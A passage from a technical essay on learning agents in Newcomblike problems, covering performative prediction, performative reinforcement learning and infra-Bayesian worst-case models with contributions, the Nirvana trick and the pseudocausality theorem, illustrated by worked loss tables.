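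Bell and colleagues conjecture a similar failure in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the learner. In five runs with a temperature of 1/log t after t episodes, the softmax learner showed no sign of settling. In five runs with ε = 0.01, an ε-greedy learner kept changing its favourite move, with more time between changes as the runs went on. They suspect that even the ε-greedy learner's action frequencies never converge, but they have proved neither claim.

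In this game, however, a learner may do better by failing to converge. Choosing uniformly is the only strongly ratifiable policy, and it averages (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3, the worst result of any policy. Always making the same move is optimal, because every round is then a draw. It isn't strongly ratifiable, because paper would beat an opponent who always plays rock. The ε-greedy learner whose highest-valued move keeps changing plays almost deterministically at any given time, so it averages about −0.09, close to the optimum of 0.

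### Stable and optimal predictions

The same gap appears in machine learning when forecasts affect what they forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose model predicts that an applicant will default. The bank therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely. The paper calls a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss when each model is evaluated on the data that its own use produces. It calls a model performatively stable if no other model would have a lower expected loss on the data that the stable model's use produces. Stability thus corresponds to strong ratifiability. In Newcomb's problem, always taking both boxes is stable, but always taking one is optimal.

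One of their examples is a biased coin. A feature X is +1 or −1, and the forecaster predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The true probability of heads is 1/2 + μX + sθX, so s measures how strongly the forecast affects the coin. With squared-error loss, the stable value of θ is μ/(1 − s) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2s).

Let μ and s both be 0.2. A forecaster that starts at θ = 0 and repeatedly retrains on the latest data moves to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches the stable value of 0.25, where its expected loss is 0.1875. The optimal value is 1/3, where the loss is about 0.1833. A bolder forecast makes the coin more predictable, but retraining does not account for this benefit because it treats the coin's bias as fixed.

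Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if s < γ/β. In the general result, s limits how far the data distribution can shift for a given change in the model's parameters. The number γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. If L limits how much the loss changes with the data, every stable model lies close to every optimal one:

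distance between their parameters ≤ 2Ls/γ.

This bound is small when forecasts have little effect and the loss is strongly curved. It sets no limit in Newcomb's problem, because the average reward is a straight line in p when the contents of the box are held fixed, so the curvature γ is zero.

Even with positive curvature, the bound can be too loose to be useful. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a problem whose only stable model is the worst one. In one instance, the parameter θ lies between −10 and 10, the data point is z = 0.75θ, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. The loss of a deployed model is therefore −0.25θ², which is lowest at θ = 10 and θ = −10. A forecaster that starts at 10 and retrains moves to 7.5, then to about 5.6, and approaches 0. Its loss rises from −25 toward 0, although each step lowers the loss on the data it has just seen. Here γ and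 β are 1 and L is 10, so the bound on the distance between the stable model and the best one is 15, while the actual distance is 10.

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extend both definitions to policies in problems with many steps. They cite Bell and colleagues' paper as possibly the only earlier work on sequential decisions, but say that its setting doesn't lead to a notion of equilibrium. However, a strongly ratifiable policy is an equilibrium in Mandal and colleagues' sense, because it is optimal in the environment it produces.

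More recent work shows that stability is easier to reach than these results suggest, at least for forecasts. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) study no-regret learners, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, judged on the same data. They prove that choosing at random among the models such a learner has used is approximately stable, no matter how the data respond to the forecasts. This avoids the problem that a single stable model may not exist or may be very hard to compute.

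In Newcomb's problem, the same guarantee makes the learner miss the optimal policy. Let p be its probability of one-boxing in an episode. If the contents of the box stayed the same, always taking both boxes would have earned 5p more on average. To have no regret against two-boxing, the learner must therefore bring its average p down to zero, which reduces its average reward to 5. Always one-boxing would have earned 10, but the hindsight comparison doesn't count this gain because it keeps the box as the predictor filled it for the learner's actual policy.

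In problems with several steps, even stability can be impossible to achieve. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, considers random mixtures of policies, with the environment responding to whichever policy the agent draws. A mixture is globally stable if no single policy would do better on average in the environments that the mixture produces. Local stability weights possible improvements by how often the deployed policies visit each state. Mandal gives an algorithm that approaches local stability however the environment responds, and an example in which every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount. A mixture can meet either condition without being optimal, because both conditions judge alternative policies in the environments that the mixture produces rather than the ones those policies would produce.

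### Assigning values to whole policies

The learner can avoid settling on a stable but suboptimal policy by estimating the average reward of each policy instead of each action. In Newcomb's problem, it could try each of the eleven policies p = 0, 0.1, …, 1 for many episodes. Its estimates would approach 5, 5.5, …, 10, and it would choose p = 1. Bell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which learners of this kind converge to the best of the policies they consider.

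This takes a lot of experience. At p = 0.9, the reward has a standard deviation of about 3.4, so the learner needs about 1,100 episodes to bring the standard error of its estimate down to 0.1. That is accurate enough to distinguish p = 0.9 from p = 1, whose average rewards differ by 0.5. With two actions, two observations and horizon 3, trying all 128 deterministic policies 1,000 times each takes 128,000 episodes. With horizon 5, it takes more than two trillion. Each trial must also last long enough for the predictor to respond to the policy being tried. If other drivers need a month to notice that a fleet has become more careful, each trial has to last longer than a month.

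A learner can save effort by assuming that similar policies have similar values. Bell and colleagues mention neural networks that take a policy as input and estimate its expected reward, but leave open how practical they would be in Newcomblike problems. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) instead estimates the slope of the average reward by comparing nearby policies, with the environment responding separately to each. In Newcomb's problem, policies with p = 0.4 and p = 0.6 have average rewards of 7 and 8, so the learner would raise p.

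Following the slope can still end at a local optimum, as happens when Dorothea starts out certain to defect against her less decisive twin. Chen and Huang prove that their method finds an approximately optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps if the environment responds smoothly and every policy visits every state often enough. They also add to the reward a bonus for randomising, which has to be large compared with how strongly the environment responds. But the bonus changes which policy is optimal. With weight λ, it lowers the best p in Newcomb's problem from 1 to 1/(1 + e^(−5/λ)), which is about 0.993 for λ = 1 and 0.73 for λ = 5.

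Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method in which the learner estimates how the data respond to the model, then calculates the best model from that estimate. In a Newcombian problem, the learner estimates ν and then computes the optimal policy as in the earlier sections. Aryal and colleagues carried out only the second stage, since they gave their agent the predictor's response. If the learner assumes the right form for the response, the two-stage method needs far fewer trials than estimating slopes. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the chance of a full box is a straight line in p, so trials at p = 0.2 and p = 0.8 are enough to predict what happens at p = 1.

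Under Nozick's rule that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises, the same trials would mislead the learner. It would find the box empty at both values of p, predict that it would also be empty at p = 1, and choose both boxes. An ε-greedy learner would also never see a full box under this rule, because it explores by randomising. A learner would have to one-box with certainty for at least one episode to discover that doing so earns more.

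## A worst-case model for an agent that does not know what was predicted

A learner that knows the general form of a predictor's response can estimate the details from a few trials, but one that doesn't has to choose among many hypotheses about the world. In reinforcement learning, a hypothesis normally gives the probability of each possible next observation, based on the actions and observations so far. "The predictor forecasts whatever I will do" does not fit this form, because it refers to the learner's own policy. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel, makes this point in a 2021 interview with Filan.

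Kosoy also argues that an agent can't have a perfect model of itself, because an agent told what it was about to do might do the opposite, and because any hypothesis the agent can work with has to take less computation than the agent itself. This argument needs some care, since a program can contain a complete description of its own code. But having that code doesn't give the agent its decision in advance, because the agent decides by running the code.

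In her solution, the agent allows that the predictor may have forecast any policy, but rules out any forecast that its own action falsifies. Under infra-Bayesian decision theory (IBDT), the agent then chooses the policy with the lowest expected loss in the worst remaining case.

### Judging a set of distributions by its worst member

An agent that averages over several models of the world needs a probability for each of them. If it has no basis for those probabilities (Knightian uncertainty), it can keep a set of distributions and judge each policy by the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy. In Kosoy's example, the world is an endless sequence of bits. The hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is 0 corresponds to the set of all distributions for which this is true. Any single distribution, including an average over the set, would also give definite probabilities for the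 odd-numbered bits.

Aryal and colleagues apply the idea to a choice between two slot-machine arms. Arm 1 pays 1 unit with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism may change both probabilities at every step. The worst-case average is 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, so the agent always pulls arm 2. It doesn't switch even if arm 1 has paid more often for a long time, because the mechanism could lower arm 1's probability as soon as the agent tried it. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the same ranges would also pull arm 2, but with some other priors it would pull arm 1.

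Another of their experiments shows that this caution can increase an agent's regret, its shortfall from the best policy for the true world. One of two arms gives higher rewards but may carry a chance of losing 1,000 units, and the infra-Bayesian agent treats the existence of this trap as an open question. When 99% of the simulated worlds had a trap, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 9.6, compared with 609.6 for a Bayesian agent that began 99% sure there was no trap. When 99% of the worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. An agent would incur a regret of 39.6 by choosing the worse arm 99 times in a safe world.

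Worst-case planning therefore works well only if the set leaves out bad cases that can't happen. In Newcomb's problem, the bad case to leave out is a false forecast. If the agent does not exclude false forecasts, the worst case for taking one box is $0 from an empty box, and the worst case for taking both is $1,000. The agent would then take both boxes to guard against a mistake that a perfect predictor never makes.

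### Contributions

Infra-Bayesian researchers use contributions to exclude false forecasts. A contribution gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1, as a probability distribution does, but the numbers may add up to less than 1. The difference between their sum and 1 represents the probability of a contradiction. The expected loss is still calculated by multiplying each outcome's loss by its number and adding the results.

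Take two outcomes, x and y, and two contributions:

- A gives 0.8 to x and 0.2 to y
- B gives 0 to x and 0.5 to y.

A is an ordinary distribution, while B has half its mass missing. Which contribution is worst depends on the losses. If x has a loss of 0 and y a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.2 under A and 0.5 under B, so the worst case is 0.5. If the losses are swapped, the expected loss is 0.8 under A and 0 under B, so the worst case is 0.8.

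The theory works with sets of contributions called supracontributions. Each is closed, convex and downward-closed, and contains the zero contribution, which gives 0 to every outcome. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members. For example, if it contains A and B, it also contains the contribution halfway between them, which gives 0.4 to x and 0.35 to y. Downward-closed means that if a contribution is in the set, so is every contribution that gives each outcome the same number or a smaller one, such as one that gives 0.8 to x and 0.1 to y. Closed means that the set includes its limit points, so a worst member always exists.

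None of these requirements affects a decision. A mixture's expected loss lies between those of its parts, and lowering a contribution's numbers can't raise its expected loss. So we can start with a few contributions, such as A and B, and add the others needed to meet the requirements without changing the worst case for any loss function.

We can also read such a set as a fuzzy set of distributions, where membership is a matter of degree. A belongs fully to the set built from A and B. The distribution that makes y certain has membership degree 0.5, because B is half of that distribution and the set contains no larger multiple of it.

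### From ν to a supra-POMDP

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the world has a hidden state. Each action changes the state with certain probabilities, and the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state. A supra-POMDP replaces those probabilities with sets of contributions.

A Newcombian problem with map ν and horizon H can be turned into a worst-case model in which each hidden state consists of the policy the predictor has forecast and the observations made so far in the episode. The agent sees only the latest observation, so the forecast stays hidden. At the start there are no observations, and the initial set leaves the forecast completely open. This set includes, for every policy, the distribution that makes that policy the forecast with certainty, along with all mixtures of these distributions and everything below them.

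Suppose the state contains the forecast π and the observations o₀ to oₖ₋₁, and the agent takes action a. There are three cases.

- If the episode is unfinished and a is the action that π gives after these observations, the probabilities of the next observation are those in ν(· | π, o₀…oₖ₋₁). The new state keeps π and adds the new observation.
- If the episode is unfinished and a is any other action, the set contains only the zero contribution. No next state is possible, and all the mass on this branch is lost.
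- If the episode already has H observations, the action has no effect. The model returns to the initial set, so every forecast is possible again.

These rules involve forecasts, actions and observations, but not the policy the agent actually follows, so a learner can hold the model as a hypothesis before it has settled on a policy. The program that Aryal and colleagues ran on Newcomb's problem did not use this construction, so its success does not test the supra-POMDP.

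The reset at the end of each episode lets a learner change its policy between episodes, and the predictor makes a new forecast for each episode. The agent's loss over several episodes is either the average loss per episode or a weighted sum in which later episodes count for less.

The model can be large. With two actions, two observations and horizon 3, it has 1,920 hidden states, one for each combination of the 128 policies and the 15 observation sequences of length 0 to 3. Turning ν into a supra-POMDP lets a learner work on the problem, but doesn't make the problem smaller.

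### Why a certain contradiction never helps the worst case

A copolicy is a rule for choosing one contribution from each set. It first selects a forecast, or a mixture of forecasts, and then selects a contribution after every action. Together, a policy and a copolicy determine a contribution over complete outcomes. The worst-case loss of a policy is its highest expected loss under any copolicy.

Lost mass adds nothing to this expected loss, because the sum runs only over outcomes that occur. If a copolicy picks a forecast that the agent is certain to contradict, every outcome contributes 0, so the expected loss is 0. Losses are never negative, so this is the lowest possible value, and picking such a forecast cannot raise the worst-case loss.

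A correct forecast loses no mass and gives the same outcome distribution as ν for the agent's policy. A copolicy can always pick the correct forecast, so a policy's worst-case loss is at least its expected loss under ν. The worst-case loss may be higher if a false forecast leads to bad outcomes on branches where the agent never contradicts it. The worst-case model may then select a policy that isn't optimal, unless the problem meets a condition called pseudocausality.

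The end points of the loss scale didn't affect the earlier calculations, but they matter once mass can go missing. A contradiction counts as a loss of 0, so it is as good for the agent as the best outcome. If losses ran from 0.5 to 1 instead, a contradiction would count as better than any outcome that can occur, and false forecasts would be even less useful for producing the worst case.

### Newcomb's problem and XOR blackmail

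In Newcomb's problem, the agent acts once and the predictor can make one of two forecasts. If we assign a loss of 0 to $1,000,000 and a loss of 1 to $1,000, the model gives the following losses.

| Policy | If the forecast is one box | If the forecast is both boxes | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000, loss 0 | Contradiction, counted as 0 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | Contradiction, counted as 0 | $1,000, loss 1 | 1 |

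A copolicy may also mix the two forecasts, but the resulting loss is a weighted average of the losses in a row, so it can't exceed the larger of them. The worst-case losses are therefore 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, the same as the expected losses under ν, and IBDT recommends taking one box. The empty box no longer counts against one-boxing, because taking one box contradicts the forecast that would have left the box empty.

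In XOR blackmail, the homeowner contradicts a false forecast only if she receives the letter, so part of the probability mass remains. If the chance of termites is 1%, the letter arrives with probability 0.99 when the predictor forecasts that she will pay, and 0.01 when it forecasts that she will refuse.

| Policy | Forecast | Outcomes that survive | Mass lost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
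| Pay | Pay | Letter and payment (0.99); termites without a letter (0.01) | 0 | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 |
| Pay | Refuse | No letter and no termites (0.99) | 0.01 | 0.99 × 0 = 0 |
| Refuse | Refuse | No letter and no termites (0.99); letter and termites (0.01) | 0 | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 |
| Refuse | Pay | Termites without a letter (0.01) | 0.99 | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 |

Paying has a loss of 0.01099 under one forecast and 0 under the other, so its worst-case loss is 0.01099. Refusing has a loss of 0.01 under both. IBDT therefore recommends refusing, and its worst-case loss again equals the optimal loss under ν.

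The last two rows tie, so a false forecast can be as bad for the agent as a correct one, even when it loses 99% of the mass. All the surviving mass falls on the outcome with termites, which has the highest loss. Repetition weakens this effect. If the homeowner always refuses and the copolicy picks the false forecast in each of n episodes, only 0.01ⁿ of the mass survives. The average loss per episode is then also 0.01ⁿ, or 0.0001 for two episodes, whereas with correct forecasts it stays at 0.01.

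### The Nirvana trick

In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Appel and Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, obtained the same effect with rewards instead of missing mass. They start from an environment that responds to the agent's policy and replace it with a set of ordinary environments, one for each policy the predictor might have forecast. If the agent's action ever differs from the forecast one, the agent enters "Nirvana", a state of very high or infinite reward. They call whatever picks the worst environment "Murphy", and it avoids any in which the agent would reach Nirvana.

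In Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box gets $1,000,000 if the prediction is correct and an infinite reward if it is wrong. An agent that takes both boxes gets $1,000 or an infinite reward in the same two cases. The worst case is $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent takes one box.

An infinite reward for an event that never happens may seem arbitrary, and Kosoy told Filan that she first introduced it as an ad hoc device. She defends it by arguing that nothing the agent observes can conflict with it, because a perfect predictor never makes a false forecast. She and Appel later found that they could use a transition to an empty set of distributions instead. An empty set represents an impossible event, and the minimum over an empty set is infinity by definition, which gives the infinite reward. A later comment under the 2020 post describes the trick as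 a former "weird hack that happens to work" that now follows directly from the mathematics. With losses and contributions, the zero contribution has the same role, and all the numbers stay finite.

Diffractor and Vanessa also describe a version in which Nirvana gives a reward of 1 at every later step. They consider it more elegant and more closely tied to learning theory, but it covers fewer decision problems than the version with infinite reward.

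The model allows only deterministic policies, because the infinite-reward version fails if the agent can randomise. An agent that tosses a coin to decide between taking one box and taking both has a 50% chance of contradicting either prediction. Its expected reward is then infinite in both environments, so tossing a coin looks better than taking one box.

Contributions keep the numbers finite, but randomising can still distort them. Suppose there are two actions and both always bring a loss of 1. An agent that tosses a coin between them contradicts either forecast half the time, so half the mass is lost and its worst-case loss is 0.5, although its actual loss is 1. The agent appears to do better only because the model's forecasts are deterministic policies, none of which can be right about a coin toss.

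Diffractor and Vanessa allow for chance by treating it as part of the environment. The agent deterministically sends a string of bits to a random number generator, observes the result and acts on it. The result is then an observation, like the colour of the next object in Nozick's example. This approach also covers biased or insecure generators, and a version of Death in Damascus in which the man has no coin to flip.

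### Weighted probabilities and regret

Sets of contributions also appear in earlier work on decision theory. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, give each distribution in a set a weight from 0 to 1. Multiplying a distribution by its weight produces a contribution, which they call a sub-probability measure. They also impose the same conditions, calling a set "regular" if it is convex, closed and downward-closed. They need these conditions to prove that an agent's preferences determine a single set, because without them several sets would lead to the same choices.

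Their decision rule, however, uses regret, which here means the difference between an action's payoff and the best payoff available in the same state of the world. The agent calculates the expected regret of each action under each distribution, multiplies it by the distribution's weight, and chooses the action whose largest weighted regret is smallest.

In Halpern and Leung's example, a robot falls down the stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. Either one cupcake is broken, which the client will accept, or ten are broken, which the client won't. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or open the container and check.

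| Action | Payoff with one broken | Payoff with ten broken | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 |

If both hypotheses have a weight of 1, minimising regret favours checking. Minimising the worst-case loss favours going back, because the worst payoff from going back is 0 and the other two actions can have negative payoffs.

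Suppose the robot learns that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. This has a probability of 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are. Halpern and Leung multiply each weight by the corresponding probability, then rescale so that the largest weight is 1, which lowers the weight of the ten-cupcake hypothesis to about 0.39. The largest weighted regret is now about 3,900 for continuing, 4,999 for checking and 10,000 for going back, so continuing is best under their rule. If we convert the payoffs to losses from 0 to 1, the largest weighted losses are about 0.39 for continuing, 0.29 for checking and 0.5 for going back, so checking is best under the loss rule. The two rules use the same weighted distributions but give different choices, both before and after the robot learns about the first 100 cupcakes.

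In Newcomb's problem, if the state of the world is the content of the opaque box, taking only that box has a regret of $1,000 whether it is full or empty, and taking both boxes has no regret. Minimising regret over these states therefore recommends taking both boxes, for the same reason as the dominance argument.

Kosoy's own reason for using losses is that minimising expected regret doesn't work well with learning. She argues that the nearest thing to learning under that rule is the study of adversarial bandits, which are simple repeated choices whose payoffs an opponent may set. In Markov decision processes, where actions also change the state, an agent would need an impractical amount of data to keep its regret low against such an opponent. IBDT is closer to a rule by Chateauneuf and Faro, which Halpern and Leung also discuss. It adds weights on the distributions to the rule of choosing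 the action with the best worst-case expected utility. Chateauneuf and Faro don't specify how to change the weights when new information arrives.

### Whether IBDT is evidential decision theory in disguise

One objection to this construction is that it only makes EDT more complicated, and for Newcomb's problem the objection is correct. An EDT agent that gives false forecasts a probability of zero also compares $1,000,000 for one box with $1,000 for both, and missing mass is just another way to remove those forecasts.

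EDT and the worst-case model differ in XOR blackmail once the letter has arrived. EDT conditions on the letter and discards the branches without one. Suppose an agent with the worst-case model did the same, keeping only the branches with a letter and rescaling the mass under each forecast to 1. Paying would have a loss of 0.001 if the forecast was that she would pay, and refusing would have a loss of 1 if the forecast was that she would refuse. An action that contradicted the forecast would count as a loss of 0. The worst-case loss would then be 0.001 for paying and 1 for refusing, so the agent would pay, as EDT recommends.

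The infra-Bayesian update rule avoids this by keeping a record of the discarded branches. Aryal and colleagues describe it using affine measures, which pair a scaled distribution with a constant called the offset. After an observation, the agent keeps the mass on the branches that agree with it and adds the expected loss of the other branches to the offset. Any rescaling then applies to the whole set of measures, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

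When the homeowner opens the letter, the forecast that she will pay has a remaining mass of 0.99 and an offset of 0.01, because with probability 0.01 she would have had termites, received no letter and lost 1. The forecast that she will refuse has a remaining mass of 0.01 and an offset of 0. Her expected losses are as follows.

| Action after the letter | If the forecast is pay | If the forecast is refuse | Worst-case loss |
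|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.01099 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.01099 |
| Refuse | 0 + 0.01 = 0.01 | 0.01 × 1 + 0 = 0.01 | 0.01 |

These are the same figures as before the letter arrived, so she still refuses. Kosoy gives counterfactual mugging as another case where updating each distribution separately would make the agent abandon the policy it judged best at the start. An EDT agent refuses to pay once it has seen heads, whereas the infra-Bayesian rule still includes the $10,000 from the tails branch in the calculation.

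Part of the objection still holds. An agent that used evidential reasoning to choose a whole policy before the letter arrived would compare 0.01099 with 0.01 and also refuse. This simpler calculation, which needs neither contributions nor a worst case, is enough if the agent already knows ν. The supra-POMDP is useful to an agent that is still learning, because it lets the agent consider the hypothesis that a predictor is involved without first assigning probabilities to the forecasts or to its own future actions.

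## When the worst-case model gives the optimal policy

In Newcomb's problem and XOR blackmail, the supra-POMDP leads to the same policy and the same loss as ν. After a small change to the transparent-box problem, the two no longer agree. In the version worked out earlier, the predictor considers what the agent would do on seeing an empty box. Suppose instead that, like Drescher's predictor, it puts the million in if and only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the box full, would take only that box.

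The agent can then receive $1,000,000, $1,000 or nothing, and we give these amounts losses of 0, 0.999 and 1. The table lists the loss of each policy under each forecast. "Both/one", for example, means taking both boxes if the million is missing and one box if it is there. A dash marks a contradiction, which counts as a loss of 0.

| Agent's policy (empty/full) | Forecast one/one | Forecast one/both | Forecast both/one | Forecast both/both | Worst case |
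|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One/one | 0 | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |
| One/both | – | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| Both/one | 0 | – | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Both/both | – | – | – | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Under ν, each policy's expected loss is the entry where the forecast matches that policy: 0 for one/one, 1 for one/both, 0 for both/one and 0.999 for both/both. The optimal loss is therefore 0, which an agent achieves with either policy that takes one box on seeing the million.

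In the worst-case model, both/one and both/both tie for the lowest loss, 0.999. IBDT therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer both/one, although that policy earns $1,000,000 from a perfect predictor and both/both earns $1,000. An IBDT agent also rejects one/one, which is optimal under ν, because it expects an empty box whatever it does and prefers $1,000 to nothing. Even if the agent happened to choose both/one and found the box full, it would have no reason to keep that policy, because its model leaves the forecast open again at the start of every episode.

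The trouble comes from a false forecast that the agent never contradicts. Suppose the agent follows both/one and the predictor forecasts both/both. The box is then empty, so the agent takes both boxes, as forecast. The two policies differ only when the box is full, and the agent doesn't see a full box, so all the probability mass remains.

Repeating the problem weakened false forecasts in XOR blackmail, but it doesn't here. The same false forecast can recur in every episode without losing mass, so the average loss stays at 0.999.

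### Pseudocausality

Call an outcome compatible with a policy if every action in it is the one that the policy gives after the observations so far. The observations themselves can be anything, however improbable. A Newcombian problem satisfies pseudocausality if it has an optimal policy π* such that

if every outcome with positive probability under π is compatible with π*, then π is also optimal.

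In other words, every suboptimal policy differs from π* after some observation that has positive probability under the suboptimal policy. The observation's probability under π* doesn't matter. Only one optimal policy needs to have this property.

The problem with the full box has two optimal policies, one/one and both/one, and neither has the property. The policy one/both is not optimal, and its only possible outcome is that the agent sees an empty box, takes it alone and gets nothing. This outcome is compatible with one/one. The policy both/both is not optimal either, and its only possible outcome, in which the agent sees an empty box and takes both, is compatible with both/one.

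The other problems satisfy the condition:

- **Newcomb's problem.** The optimal policy is to take one box. The only other policy always leads to taking both, which is incompatible with it.
- **XOR blackmail.** The optimal policy is to refuse. A policy of paying leads to a letter and a payment with probability 0.99, and the payment is incompatible with refusing. The other possible outcome, termites without a letter, is compatible with both policies, but a single incompatible outcome is enough.
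- **Counterfactual mugging.** The optimal policy is to pay. A policy of refusing leads to a refusal whenever the coin lands heads.
- **The empty-box version.** The optimal policy is one/both. Under one/one, the agent sees a full box and takes one, whereas the optimal policy takes both. Under the other two policies, it sees an empty box and takes both, whereas the optimal policy takes one.

The empty-box version shows why the definition uses probabilities under the suboptimal policy. The optimal policy and both/both differ only when the box is empty, which an agent with the optimal policy never sees if the forecast is correct. But if the predictor falsely forecasts both/both, the agent sees an empty box and takes only that box, which contradicts the forecast.

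In the two problems that the previous section did not work through, the model gives the right answer even for a single episode. In the empty-box version, the worst-case loss of each of the four policies equals its expected loss under ν. The calculation for counterfactual mugging follows.

| Policy | If the forecast is pay | If the forecast is refuse | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495 | 0.5 |
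| Refuse on heads | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 0.990 + 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.990 | 0.990 |

If the forecast is false, the agent contradicts it on heads and only the tails branch remains. An agent that pays gets nothing in that branch, because the predictor predicted a refusal. The resulting loss of 0.495 is slightly less than the 0.5 from a correct forecast.

When pseudocausality fails, the model's lowest loss stays above the optimal loss however often the problem repeats. For every optimal policy, a copolicy can then forecast some suboptimal policy without contradiction, and the agent incurs that suboptimal policy's loss. If the agent follows a suboptimal policy, a correct forecast is enough to give it a higher loss than the optimum. The worst-case loss is therefore at least the second-lowest loss that a policy can have under ν, which is 0.999 in the problem with the full box.

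### The theorem

*FUNDAMENTALS OF INFRA-BAYESIANISM*, an overview of a series of posts on the theory, presents pseudocausality as the condition that connects optimality in the supra-POMDP with optimality in the Newcombian problem. The theorem concerns an endless series of episodes in which later losses count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total loss is

(1 − γ) × (L₀ + γL₁ + γ²L₂ + …),

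where L₀ is the loss in the first episode, L₁ the loss in the second, and so on. The weights add up to 1. As γ approaches 1, they spread over more and more episodes. The first 100 episodes carry 63% of the weight when γ is 0.99, but only 1% when γ is 0.9999.

For a problem that satisfies pseudocausality, the theorem has two parts:

1. As γ approaches 1, the lowest worst-case loss in the supra-POMDP approaches the optimal loss under ν.
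2. Take one policy for each γ, and suppose that the gap between its worst-case loss and the lowest possible worst-case loss shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. Then its expected loss under ν approaches the optimal loss.

The second part is the useful one for an agent, because it means that doing well in the model leads to doing well against the predictor. If a learner's hypotheses include the repeated Newcomb's problem in this form, it can keep its regret low on that problem only by converging to one-boxing. The value-based learners discussed earlier have no such guarantee.

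### How the proof works

No policy has a worst-case loss below L*, the optimal loss under ν, because a copolicy can make the correct forecast in every episode.

We still need to find a policy whose worst-case loss is close to L*. The candidate policy follows π*, the optimal policy in the definition of pseudocausality, in every episode.

If a forecast π has no chance of producing a contradiction in an episode, every possible outcome of π is compatible with π*. By pseudocausality, π is then optimal too, so the agent's loss is L*. A harmful forecast, meaning one that raises the loss above L*, must therefore lose some mass. There are only finitely many forecasts, so the largest mass c that survives a harmful one is less than 1. As before, we can ignore mixtures of forecasts.

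Now suppose that a copolicy makes harmful forecasts in m episodes. Two limits apply to the total loss.

- At most cᵐ of the mass survives, and no loss exceeds 1, so the total is at most cᵐ.
- Even if we ignore the missing mass, the loss is at most 1 in each of those m episodes and at most L* in the others. The total is highest when the harmful forecasts come first, where the weights are largest, and it is then 1 − γᵐ + γᵐL*.

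The worst-case loss therefore can't exceed the largest value, over all m, of

min(cᵐ, 1 − γᵐ + γᵐL*).

A copolicy that makes many harmful forecasts loses nearly all the mass, and one that makes few affects only a small part of the total. To show that these two limits cover every case, choose M so large that cᴹ is tiny. If m ≥ M, the first limit keeps the loss tiny. If m < M, the second limit keeps the loss below 1 − γᴹ + γᴹL*, which approaches L* as γ approaches 1. This proves the first part of the theorem.

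The second part follows because a policy's expected loss under ν lies between L* and its worst-case loss. If the worst-case loss approaches L*, so does the expected loss.

The argument fails for the full box because c would be 1. The false forecast of both/both raises the loss from 0 to 0.999 without losing any mass, so the first limit never falls below 1.

### A predictor that sometimes fills the box anyway

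Adding a little noise restores pseudocausality. Suppose the predictor always fills the box when it forecasts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full, and fills it with probability ε when it forecasts that the agent would take both. All four payoffs are now possible, so the losses are 0 for $1,001,000, about 0.000999 for $1,000,000, about 0.999 for $1,000, and 1 for nothing.

Under ν, the two policies that take one box on seeing the million have a loss of 0.000999. The policy both/both has a loss of 0.999(1 − ε), and one/both has a loss of 1 − ε. Taking one box on seeing the million is therefore optimal as long as ε is below 0.999.

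An agent that follows both/both now sees a full box with probability ε and takes both boxes. Neither optimal policy would do this, so the outcome is incompatible with either. The same is true of one/both, so the problem satisfies pseudocausality for any ε above zero.

The model still can't identify the optimal policy in a single episode. Let ε be 0.01, and suppose the agent follows both/one while the forecast is both/both. With probability 0.99, the box is empty and the agent takes both boxes, for a loss of 0.999. With probability 0.01, the box is full and the agent takes only one, which contradicts the forecast and adds no loss. The expected loss is 0.99 × 0.999, or about 0.989. The both/both policy has the same worst-case loss, so the two policies tie, as they did without noise.

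Over several episodes, the tie breaks. If the forecast is false in m of n episodes, only (1 − ε)ᵐ of the mass survives, and all of it lies on a run in which the agent finds the box empty m times and full n − m times. The expected average loss of both/one is therefore

(1 − ε)ᵐ × [0.999m + 0.000999(n − m)] / n.

A contradiction in one episode removes the whole run, including any losses from earlier episodes. The worst case is the m that maximizes this expression.

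| Episodes (n) | Worst number of false forecasts (m) | Worst-case average loss of both/one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.989 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.903 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.366 |
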